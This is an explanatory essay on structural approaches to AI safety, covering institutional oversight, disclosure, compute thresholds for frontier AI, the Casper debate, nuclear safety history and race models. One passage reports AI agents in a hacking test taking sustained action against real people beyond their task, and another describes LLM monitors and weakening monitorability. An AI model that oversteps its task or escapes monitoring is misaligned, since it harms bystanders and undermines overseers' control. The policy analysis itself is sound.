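# Structural approaches to AI safety: transparency, shared oversight and institutional design

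## What it means to make AI safer through institutions

Structural approaches to AI safety are meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI by changing the rules, incentives and oversight that developers and states work under. Examples include a law that makes a company publish its test results and a board committee that can delay a product. Most technical research on AI safety instead takes a single-system approach, in which researchers train, test or monitor one AI system so that it behaves as intended. Much of that research concerns alignment, the effort to get an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

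Suppose a company releases a model that can guide a beginner through an attack on a hospital's computer network, and someone uses it to carry out such an attack. An engineer investigating the case would ask what was wrong with the model. Perhaps its training data contained too much working attack code. Perhaps the model refused plain requests for help but complied when the user rephrased them, and the company's testers never tried the rephrasing.

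Suppose an AI model is used in an attack after its release. A public inquiry might start by asking who could have stopped the release and who had a duty to. It might find that a tester noticed the danger two weeks before launch and reported it, as the job required, but had no power to delay the release. The chief executive had that power but no duty to use it. A government agency had neither the power nor the duty, because nobody was required to tell it that the model existed. Better training might well have prevented this attack, but the same people would still have handled the company's next model with the same powers and duties.

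In practice, the two approaches depend on each other. A test for hacking ability is a single-system tool. A rule that someone must run the test before release, and hold the model back if the result is bad, is structural, but it is worth little if the test is poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, adds that effective technical safeguards do not ensure safety by themselves, because developers differ in whether and how they adopt them. Some researchers, including Stephen Casper, go further and argue for putting institutions first.

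### Accident, misuse and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) did much to bring the word "structural" into this debate. Analysts at the time mostly divided AI risks into two categories. Accident risk meant harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse risk meant people using AI unethically, for instance by faking a video to disrupt an election. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes, which leads policymakers to focus on that step too, by trying to make the engineer more careful or to deter the criminal.

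They proposed structural risk as a third perspective. It covers harm that arises when a technology changes people's situation and incentives, or when existing incentives shape what people do with the technology. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. Any harm the railways contributed to fits neither of the older categories, because the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

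They propose asking whether the risk would have dropped much if one person had behaved differently. If so, it is probably enough to describe the risk in terms of accident or misuse. If not, they suggest thinking of an avalanche, and asking how the slope became so steep instead of what set the snow moving.

AI could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that its weapons would survive a first strike. If AI made hidden submarines and mobile missiles easier to track, a government with purely defensive motives might feel pressure to escalate early. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is.

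Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate how incentives act on AI with the case of a self-driving Uber car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. By their account, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had deliberately switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but the career and market pressures would still have been there.

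The Uber case also shows that the three labels work badly as separate categories. It was an accident in that nobody meant to hurt anyone, but the engineers knowingly accepted a danger, which is closer to negligence, and the incentives behind their choice were structural. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah worried that "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation did wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing. It would be wrong to conclude from the Uber case that nobody is to blame, since structural remedies often make blame more definite by giving a named person the duty to decide and penalising a failure to do so.

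A structural approach is also different from a structural risk. It is a remedy, and it can address any of the three kinds of risk. For example, an audit may catch a fault that would have caused an accident, and a rule about who gets access to a model may prevent misuse. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) uses "structural" in another sense, to mean that language models absorb patterns in how people treat each other, including coercion and blackmail, from their training text. That claim is about what models learn, and it would hold whatever rules applied to companies.

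### Governing companies and governing AI agents

In this field, "institution" can also mean a system of rules and incentives for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human intervention. Agents that behave well alone may behave badly together. Pricing agents, for example, can each pursue the goal their owner set and still end up keeping prices high, without anyone telling them to collude. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes to handle this with a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how the system records and reviews evidence. Monitors watch the agents as they run, and rewards and sanctions are meant to make obeying the rules each agent's best option.

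A governance graph borrows a good deal from human institutions, but its members are pieces of software, and its operator can rewrite the rules overnight. Laws and audits for developers, by contrast, bind people and firms, who can lobby, sue, hide documents or move abroad. The graph is closer to a single-system approach applied to many systems at once. Engineers have to build it, but someone outside the company still has to make sure the company installs it and leaves it switched on, and structural approaches to AI safety deal with that oversight.

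### What developers know and others do not

An information asymmetry exists when one party to a relationship knows much more than the other. It does most damage in what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal relies on an agent to act on its behalf, the agent has interests of its own, and the principal cannot fully see what the agent knows or does. (An agent in this sense is a person or a firm, and need not have anything to do with AI agents.)

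Suppose a hospital hires a developer to supply a model that sorts patients' messages by urgency. The developer's tests show that the model misses some emergencies when patients write in a second language, but the hospital sees only a demonstration and a short summary. Before signing, the hospital cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, so a careful developer has trouble charging for the extra care. After signing, it cannot see whether the developer still tests each update. To protect itself, the hospital can demand the full test results, pay an expert to check them, or write a penalty into the contract.

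The patients have none of these. They never chose the developer and may not know it exists. The public is in much the same position with a company that trains a very capable model, except that a government can act for the public if it has the knowledge and the legal power. Involving a government makes the chain of reporting longer. A tester reports to managers, managers to a board, the company to an official, and the official to elected politicians, and each has some reason to pass on less than they know.

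Developers of the most capable models know far more about them than outsiders do. They know what data they used for training, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of this stays undisclosed. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, such as when it protects a model from theft. Outsiders cannot easily learn the same things by building a similar model, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Leading companies also have internal models that are more capable than any the public can use.

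Disclosure alone would not be enough, because companies and the public also have different interests. When harm falls on third parties, arrives late or is hard to trace, the company that caused it may never pay the full cost, so it has less reason to spend money on prevention. Even a well-informed public is poorly protected if it has no power over a release.

The same economics also applies between a user and an AI system, with the AI system as the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) compares a user choosing an AI agent to an employer assessing a job candidate, who knows far more about their own competence than the employer does. The comparison is harder to apply to disclosure, because nobody yet knows how to establish what an AI system "knows". It is easier to establish what a company knows, because a court or an inspector can ask for its files and question its employees.

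### Which companies count as frontier developers

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Leading AI companies*, a page tracking the industry from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes them as a handful of companies and laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI are two of the best known. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

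A law that applies to the "most capable" AI models needs a precise threshold for which models it covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes choosing a threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what someone can measure. Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on computing power. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* use the same figure.

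The number is the total of single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication, performed during all of a model's training. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach it, and 10,000 such chips would need about 116 days. California's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward), but not the computing used to run the finished model.

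California adds a revenue test, under which a developer is a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All revenue counts, so a conglomerate with a modest AI division easily meets this test, while a small company with a very capable model has lighter duties. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller developers, or those behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary. The European Union's AI Act instead uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks", and an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, used a training cost of $100 million.

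Computing power is a useful proxy for capability, but a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate, it would grow from the European threshold to the Californian one in about 20 months. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to handle many more qualifying models or keep raising the threshold.

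Training compute has also become a less reliable proxy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that early rules focused on pre-training, the first and once dominant stage of training, but reinforcement learning and the computing a model uses as it runs have since grown in importance. California's definition covers reinforcement learning but not running a model for longer to get better answers, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold addresses the latter. A developer could also stay under the threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. Developers report their own compute figures, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, neither the European Union, the United States nor the United Kingdom has an independent technical means of checking them, so the information asymmetry extends to which developers the law covers.

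The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from an international organisation based in Beijing, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed numerical threshold. A capability definition is closer to what people worry about, and it suits a report. But it is awkward in a statute, because a company may not know what a model can do until it has trained it, and the company usually runs the tests itself. California has asked its Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definitions in its law. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

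### Where an arrangement can act

In the imagined hospital case, somebody could have intervened at several levels. The nearest level is inside the company, where a safety officer or a board committee might have had the authority to delay the launch. People at this level have the best information and can act within hours, but they work for the firm that wants to launch.

Arrangements with outsiders leave less of the judgement to the company. They might have required it to publish its tests, give an auditor access to its files or report the tester's warning to an authority. Outsiders are less likely to have a stake in the release, but they see only what their access allows.

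Companies can also bind one another through an industry body that sets standards and checks whether members meet them. This addresses the fear that a rival will skip testing and release its product first, which no company can remove alone. The weakness is that the members are judging themselves.

A state can require a test, fine a company that hides the result, or forbid the release. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the biggest practical obstacle tends to be regulators' lack of resources and competence. Progress so far has been limited. When the World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on public information up to August 2026, fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

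No higher authority can compel states to follow common rules. A company can train a model in one country and cause harm in another, or move to wherever the rules are loosest. Governments that want common rules have to agree on them, monitor compliance and be able to punish violations, and they give up some freedom of action by doing so. National and international regulation can support each other. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), whose title refers to the UN's nuclear agency and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, suggests making access to the newest AI chips conditional on joining a common scheme of regulation. Rival states have managed to agree on common rules before. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and is still in force, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which lasted thirty years before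 the United States withdrew in 2002.

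## Arguments for and against putting institutions first

Stephen Casper argued in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025) that people who worry about advanced AI put too much effort into alignment and too little into institutions. His argument starts from a guess that, if AI transforms the world and humanity survives, a great many people will get the technology, rather than a small coalition controlling it. He thinks power sits in complicated global structures that are hard to overthrow, and he points out that no country used nuclear weapons to dominate the world in the 1940s, although one might have.

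Casper then argues that once many people have powerful AI, alignment will keep everyone safe only if the combined effects of many systems and users cause no catastrophe and the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible. He considers both conditions highly uncertain, and thinks some frontier developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless once the technology has spread. He concludes that the AI safety community should prioritize building government capacity, increasing transparency and accountability, and preparing for disasters.

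### Casper's two conditions

Alignment cannot prevent some harms from combined effects. Aligning the pricing agents described earlier more closely with their owners, for example, would not stop them from keeping prices high. It is much less clear that effects like these could add up to a catastrophe, and Casper cites other researchers on this point instead of arguing it himself. His argument requires only that such a catastrophe be possible, but that is not enough to decide what to work on. Someone who puts the chance of a system-wide catastrophe at 2% and the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at 20% can accept Casper's condition and still work only on alignment.

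The condition about responsible people fails more easily, because one reckless developer among many is enough. A government could plausibly vet every company able to build the most dangerous systems if there were only three, but it would miss some if there were hundreds. Having many developers also weakens Casper's own remedies. A government that inspects every developer on its territory has no power over a reckless one abroad, and a malicious developer will lie about its tests. Of Casper's priorities, only disaster preparedness still works against people who ignore the rules.

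### Whether "not enough" means "less important"

Even if alignment is not enough for safety, it could still be the most important thing to work on, so Casper's two conditions are not enough to make his case. He also argues that progress on alignment can do harm by speeding up AI development and giving malicious users a tool that does what they ask. Based on the history of war and of engineering disasters, he thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely to start with people who were following the best safety practices of their time. If he is right, improving those practices would help less than getting more people to follow the existing ones.

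His main example is nuclear technology. The technical problem of what he calls "nuclear alignment" is virtually solved, because power stations make electricity and bombs destroy cities when their users want them to. But institutional problems still leave people in danger of nuclear war. The comparison does show that a technology can do exactly what its operators want and still be dangerous.

It is weaker as a reason to put engineering second. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, described some of the engineering in *On the Brink*, his American Scholar review of a history of American nuclear weapons. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratory designed devices to keep a warhead from detonating if someone dropped it or it caught fire. They then had to persuade the Pentagon to install them, often over the objections of senior Air Force officials who feared that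 the weapons would be less ready for use. Those objections were the kind of institutional problem Casper has in mind, but the Pentagon could install the devices only because engineers had invented them.

The nuclear record lends some support to Casper's worry that safety engineering can backfire. In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan warned that a broad policy of making new nuclear states' weapons safer could be highly counterproductive because of how it would affect those states' beliefs. He still favoured sharing technology that improved safety and security without improving readiness. In alignment research, safety is harder to separate from other improvements, because a model that follows its operator's intentions more closely is also a better product.

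### The replies to Casper

In a comment on Casper's essay, a reader who works on technical alignment objected that hardly anyone in the field thinks alignment is sufficient, though the commenter does think it is necessary. Without it, the commenter argued, people would know how to build ever more powerful systems that do not care whether humans live or die, and more and more people would build them because doing so would be profitable. Institutions could then protect people only by preventing anyone from ever building such systems, and the commenter doubts that a ban could hold forever.

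The same commenter compared best practice in AI to biosafety level 4, the strictest precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and complained that at least one laboratory studies potential pandemic viruses at level 2. That is a reason to press for level 4, but it does not mean that inventing level 4 was a waste of time.

This reply looks stronger now than it did in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk. AISI wants to work out better practices with developers, and these could later inform formal standards. So for some risks, a regulator cannot yet hold companies to best practice, because nobody has settled what it is.

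Casper answered that he has nothing against alignment solutions, but thinks frontier companies and their allies focus on them more than their usefulness warrants. He also said he does not think safety requires getting better at alignment, because people are more likely than not good enough at it already. Much of the disagreement is about whether current methods suffice. If they do, the danger lies mostly with people who fail to use them, but if they don't, careful developers are dangerous too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that alignment is not solved and that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. That counts against Casper's view, though misbehaviour in a test is much less serious than a catastrophe.

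Another commenter objected to the word "neverending". The commenter argued that if people get powerful AI and can align or control it, they will coordinate far better than they do now, because being smarter solves most coordination problems. Today's institutional worries would then last a few decades at most. Casper suspected that this view assumed normal institutions would lose control to some small regime. He thinks that is unlikely, and added that people can easily use such a belief to justify harmful acts. The commenter denied making that assumption and expected institutions to change with technology, as they have before.

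Better AI would probably help where people fail to agree because they misjudge each other or cannot check each other's promises. It would help less where their interests conflict. For example, two rival governments with equally capable AI advisers might each still want to be ahead. The help would also come only after someone had built and aligned the AI, so today's institutions would have to manage the years before then, which may be the most dangerous.

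### Reform and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also treat alignment as one defence among several, but they put more weight than Casper does on reforming existing institutions. They set out their position on a chart whose first axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform the world. The second shows how seriously people take bottlenecks, such as regulation and professional habits, that slow a technology's effects after its invention.

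Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the power of AI and the bottlenecks seriously, and think few people do. In their view, many heads of AI companies take the power seriously but ignore the bottlenecks, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI progress as the main way to keep society safe. They think defenders of the status quo take the bottlenecks seriously, but treat today's organisations and professions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

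Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Enthusiasts predict that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. The researchers agree with the sceptics about the trials, but also ask how to make drug testing faster, for instance by removing barriers to tests in computer simulations. The same reasoning applies to safety oversight, because an approval process that takes two years would be a poor check on models that companies replace every few months.

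In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) propose a resilience agenda for American critical infrastructure, where they think AI adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against its risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protections in addition to alignment and keeping models from people who would misuse them. They argue that the most neglected protection is resilience, a society's ability to withstand a shock and recover. A hospital is resilient if it can keep treating patients after an attack shuts down its computers.

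Unlike a rule for developers, resilience works no matter who built the AI or whether they obeyed the law. But it only helps with harms that people can recover from, and it takes time to build. Kapoor and colleagues expect to have some time, because they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). If AI's effects arrive much faster than they expect, reform and resilience may both come too late, and the case for alignment, or for slowing down, grows stronger.

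The case for institutions is also political. Leicht, in *The New AI Policy Frontier*, argues that most policies for controlling and aligning a few powerful systems failed because they went against strong incentives, though California's 2025 law is an exception. Developers wanted to release quickly, governments wanted to keep up with rivals, and customers disliked chatbots that refuse requests. Leicht sees more promise in proposals that preserve ordinary people's economic and political power. These make sense even for someone who cares only about catastrophe, because many AI catastrophe scenarios include a breakdown of economic and political institutions along the way. Leicht concedes that none of these proposals is a "plan" in the sense that robust alignment is. Alignment would remove a particular danger if it worked, while stronger institutions only improve the odds of dealing with whatever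 problems arise.

### Can organisations run hazardous technology safely?

The case for institutions depends on people being able to build organisations that are careful enough. Social scientists have argued about this since 1979, when a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, the sociologist Charles Perrow called the usual responses, such as new training and better equipment, useful but minor.

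Perrow thought the cause of accidents lay in the system. A nuclear plant is interactively complex, meaning its parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. It is also tightly coupled, so trouble in one part spreads before anyone has time to understand it. A normal accident needs both properties, because, as the encyclopedia entry *Normal Accidents* explains, failures that interact unexpectedly are not sufficient if people have enough time to solve the problem. Perrow concluded that accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties, and that extra safety devices can make them more likely by adding complexity.

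Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. They concluded that the right habits can prevent the kind of accidents Perrow described. *High reliability organizations* (2019) summarises their findings: leaders put safety first, independent checks back each other up, everyone learns from near misses, and the people closest to a danger have authority to act. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

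*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticizes both schools. Perrow's theory implies high accident rates for aircraft and nuclear weapons, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident. Mining, which Perrow ranked as less complex and less tightly coupled, has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by its accident rate, which would make his theory circular.

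The high-reliability researchers had looked only at organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether these organisations' habits had produced the records. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft well apart, so that controllers can correct a mistake before it causes harm.

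The organisations in these studies also had advantages that few others share. Their staff had almost complete technical knowledge of their work, the technology changed slowly, and safety was their purpose or close to it. The researchers visited the carriers in peacetime, when the navy lost little by cancelling flights in bad weather. A frontier AI developer has none of these advantages. Its engineers cannot fully predict what a new model will do, its products change every few months, and it has to compete with other companies to sell them. An AI company that copied the carrier crews' habits would probably get less safety from them than the navy does.

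Some habits should transfer better than others. The sailor's veto works because it can only abort a landing. Aborting is almost always safe, so the sailor does not need to understand the whole operation. A tester's power to delay a model's release would work the same way, provided that waiting is safe.

Leveson and colleagues also warn against confusing reliability with safety. When NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, every part had worked as specified. The landing legs produced normal electronic noise as they unfolded. The software interpreted the noise as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. Companies can fail in the same way. In the imagined inquiry described earlier, the tester reported the danger and the chief executive broke no rule, but the company still released the dangerous model.

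Nuclear weapons were a hard test of both theories because their safety record looked excellent. Sagan went through formerly classified archives for his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found what its publisher, Princeton University Press, calls a hidden history of "close calls". Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes his account of one from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The military was putting nuclear warheads on missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. One missile carried no warhead because it was due for a test flight, and the base launched it on schedule at 4 a.m. on 26 October. Leaders in Washington, who were closely watching the Soviet missiles in Cuba, did not know about the launch.

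Sagan's conclusion was closer to Perrow's. In *Limits of safety*, a summary of his research, he wrote that extra safety devices in such complex organisations often share hidden weaknesses and fail together, that tight coupling lets one failure quickly cause others, and that members' own interests limit what the organisation learns from accidents. He described later cases in The American Scholar. In 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that its pilots thought were conventional. Nobody had checked, because everyone assumed someone else would. In Arkansas in 1980, a repairman dropped a socket that pierced a missile's fuel tank, and the missile later exploded, killing a mechanic. The Air Force blamed the dead man for switching on a fan without orders, but a surviving colleague strongly disputed this.

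Leveson and colleagues point out that the near misses in Sagan's book could be evidence of luck or of a robust system. Asking what prevented the worst in each case helps somewhat to tell which. In Arkansas the explosion threw a nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the final arming mechanisms were not active, so a designed safeguard held. In 2007 an accident was avoided only because the plane did not crash. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* gives a similarly mixed account of earlier accidents with armed bombers. Several nearly caused nuclear explosions, but at least some of the safety systems worked. Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* draws a modest lesson about redundancy from Sagan: adding guards at nuclear plants needs careful thought but may still bring a substantial benefit.

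Removing a hazard is often better than adding another layer of protection. In 1968 an American bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the next day the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air on alert. Leveson and colleagues consider removing the hazard the most effective remedy and usually the cheapest, but it also means giving up the hazard's benefits, in this case bombers that could retaliate at once.

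AISI had an accident in 2026 when AI agents in a test of hacking ability took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that testers had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. AISI reported the incident publicly and paused its riskiest tests. It resumed most of its work after restricting internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs its tests. Restricting internet access loosens the coupling between a test and the outside world, much as wide spacing loosens the coupling between aircraft.

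The accident is a problem for Casper's expectation that disasters will start with people who neglect best practice, because specialists in AI safety were running this test. He could reply that they lacked controls they should have had. But they adopted those controls only after the accident, and best practice often develops in response to accidents.

### What overseers can measure

An auditor can certify only what someone knows how to measure. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), another AISI report, draws on 25 interviews with experts and describes oversight as auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A law can require a company to do all this, but it cannot supply the methods.

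Developers now commonly use one language model to monitor another. The monitor reads an AI agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and can block an action before it causes harm. This fails if misbehaviour leaves no sign in what the monitor reads. In their December report, Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. If that continues, a company could obey a monitoring law in full, keep records in which an auditor would find nothing wrong, and still miss the behaviour that worried lawmakers.

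Technical research depends on institutions in turn. AISI could track this trend because it tests frontier models before their release, which requires an arrangement between a government and the developers. Reversing the trend may also take more than research. If models that are easier to monitor are slower or less capable, a developer that adopts them alone could lose customers to competitors.

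## Why competing developers cut safety

A developer that takes precautions its rivals skip may fall behind, and the fear of this can make every developer less careful than it would like to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. The model leaves out most of the complexity of real companies, but it shows which features of a race reduce safety, and therefore what a law or an agreement would have to change.

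### The race model

In a simple model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

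A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with an e of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an e of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. A company that expects to go bankrupt if a rival wins also has a high e, even if it does not dislike the rival.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D and chooses safety level s. The team behind can win only by choosing a level below s − D. Conceding the race is worth s(1 − e) to that team, because the leader's AI is safe with probability s. Undercutting the leader is worth almost s − D, because the team would then win with an AI that is safe with almost that probability. It therefore undercuts whenever s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The highest safety level the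 leader can hold is D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (D/e) | Chance of disaster | Value of conceding, s(1 − e) | Value of undercutting, s − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |

In each row, conceding and undercutting are worth the same to the team behind, so it has no reason to cut further. Suppose instead that e is 0.5 and the leader starts with complete safety. The team behind would get 0.5 by conceding and almost 0.8 by undercutting, so it undercuts. The leader then trims its precautions to get back in front, the team behind trims again, and they stop only when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.4. The leader's expected payoff is now 0.4 instead of 1, and the other team's is 0.2 instead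 of 0.5. Both would have done better if the leader had won with full precautions, but they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can raise its own payoff by changing only its own choice.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less about capabilities. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability decides the race and skipping precautions gains little. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if every team knows both capabilities.

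A team that knows nothing about capabilities cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, but it knows the cut would make its own AI more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner takes risks only when all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, even if both are highly capable. Public information is not always the most dangerous case, though. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 50% when teams have no information, 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

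Total ignorance was perhaps a fair description in 2013, when, as Armstrong and colleagues noted, researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. It fits less well now that companies can test each other's released models. Later work also narrows the warning about information. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model states competing over a dangerous military technology. They find that revealing rivals' capabilities may lead states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, or harder if they learn they are close. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. The 2013 model is an extreme case, since any lead wins outright.

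The danger comes from knowing a rival's capability, c, so companies can still disclose their safety practices. A company can describe how it guards its models against theft or misuse without revealing how close it is to the next breakthrough. Such disclosure also lets rivals check whether the company keeps its promises, which they will want to know before making their own. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of this trust. In practice, information about safety and capability overlaps. For instance, a report on how well a model can hack helps outsiders judge the danger, but it also reveals the state of the art to competitors.

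### What rules and agreements could change

Sharing the gains lowers e. Suppose e is 1 and the winner must give a third of its gains to the loser. Winning is then worth 2/3 and losing to a safe rival is worth 1/3, half as much, as if e were 0.5. In the example with a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the race model to a pledge by AI companies, made in advance, to share extremely large profits. Profit-sharing would lower e less for a government that fears what a rival state would do with the AI, because its concern isn't financial.

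Armstrong and colleagues did not model an enforced minimum safety standard, but one is easy to add. Let e be 1 and the lead 0.2 again, and suppose a regulator forbids any safety level below 0.5. The leader can now raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.7, well above the legal minimum, because the team behind would have to break the law to beat it. If e were 0.25, the same minimum would change nothing, because the team behind would not go below 0.6 even without it.

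If a safety floor binds only the leader, the team behind wins with a safety level just under 0.3. An unregulated race gives 0.2 if e is 1 and 0.4 if e is 0.5, so the floor improves safety slightly in the first case and reduces it in the second. The common complaint that a country or company makes the world less safe by holding itself alone to a higher standard is therefore right in this model only for some values of e.

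Licensing could limit the number of teams, as could mergers, which Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging. With e = 1, µ = 2 and public capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%, because the average gap between the top two shrinks from about 0.67 to 0.33. But when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, the researchers found that adding teams can lower the risk, because a weak and reckless winner becomes less likely. Licensing could also help by excluding the least careful companies, but the model does not include this effect because all its teams are equally willing to take risks.

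The value of µ is harder to influence. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines it, and that the best available option may be to steer research towards methods where developers gain little by being reckless.

### Conditions for cooperation

If both teams would be better off being careful, they might agree to be. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names five conditions that make this more likely. Each company expects the others to cooperate (high trust) and gains a lot if they all do (shared upside). It loses little if it is careful alone (low exposure) and gains little by cheating while others are careful (low advantage). Finally, every company suffers if nobody is careful (shared downside).

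Whether trust can make companies careful depends on their payoffs. Suppose two companies each get 8 if both are careful and 2 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by being careless whatever the other does, so trust doesn't help. But if a fine cuts the 10 to 6, a company does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If the careful company also gets 3 instead of 0 when its rival is careless, perhaps because customers reward it, it does better by being careful whatever it expects its rival to do.

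Askell and colleagues also recommend correcting mistaken beliefs, for example that companies can safely ignore the risks, or that their interests conflict more than they really do. They think misunderstandings may be especially harmful between countries with different languages and cultures. Antitrust law also limits the agreements that competing companies may make.

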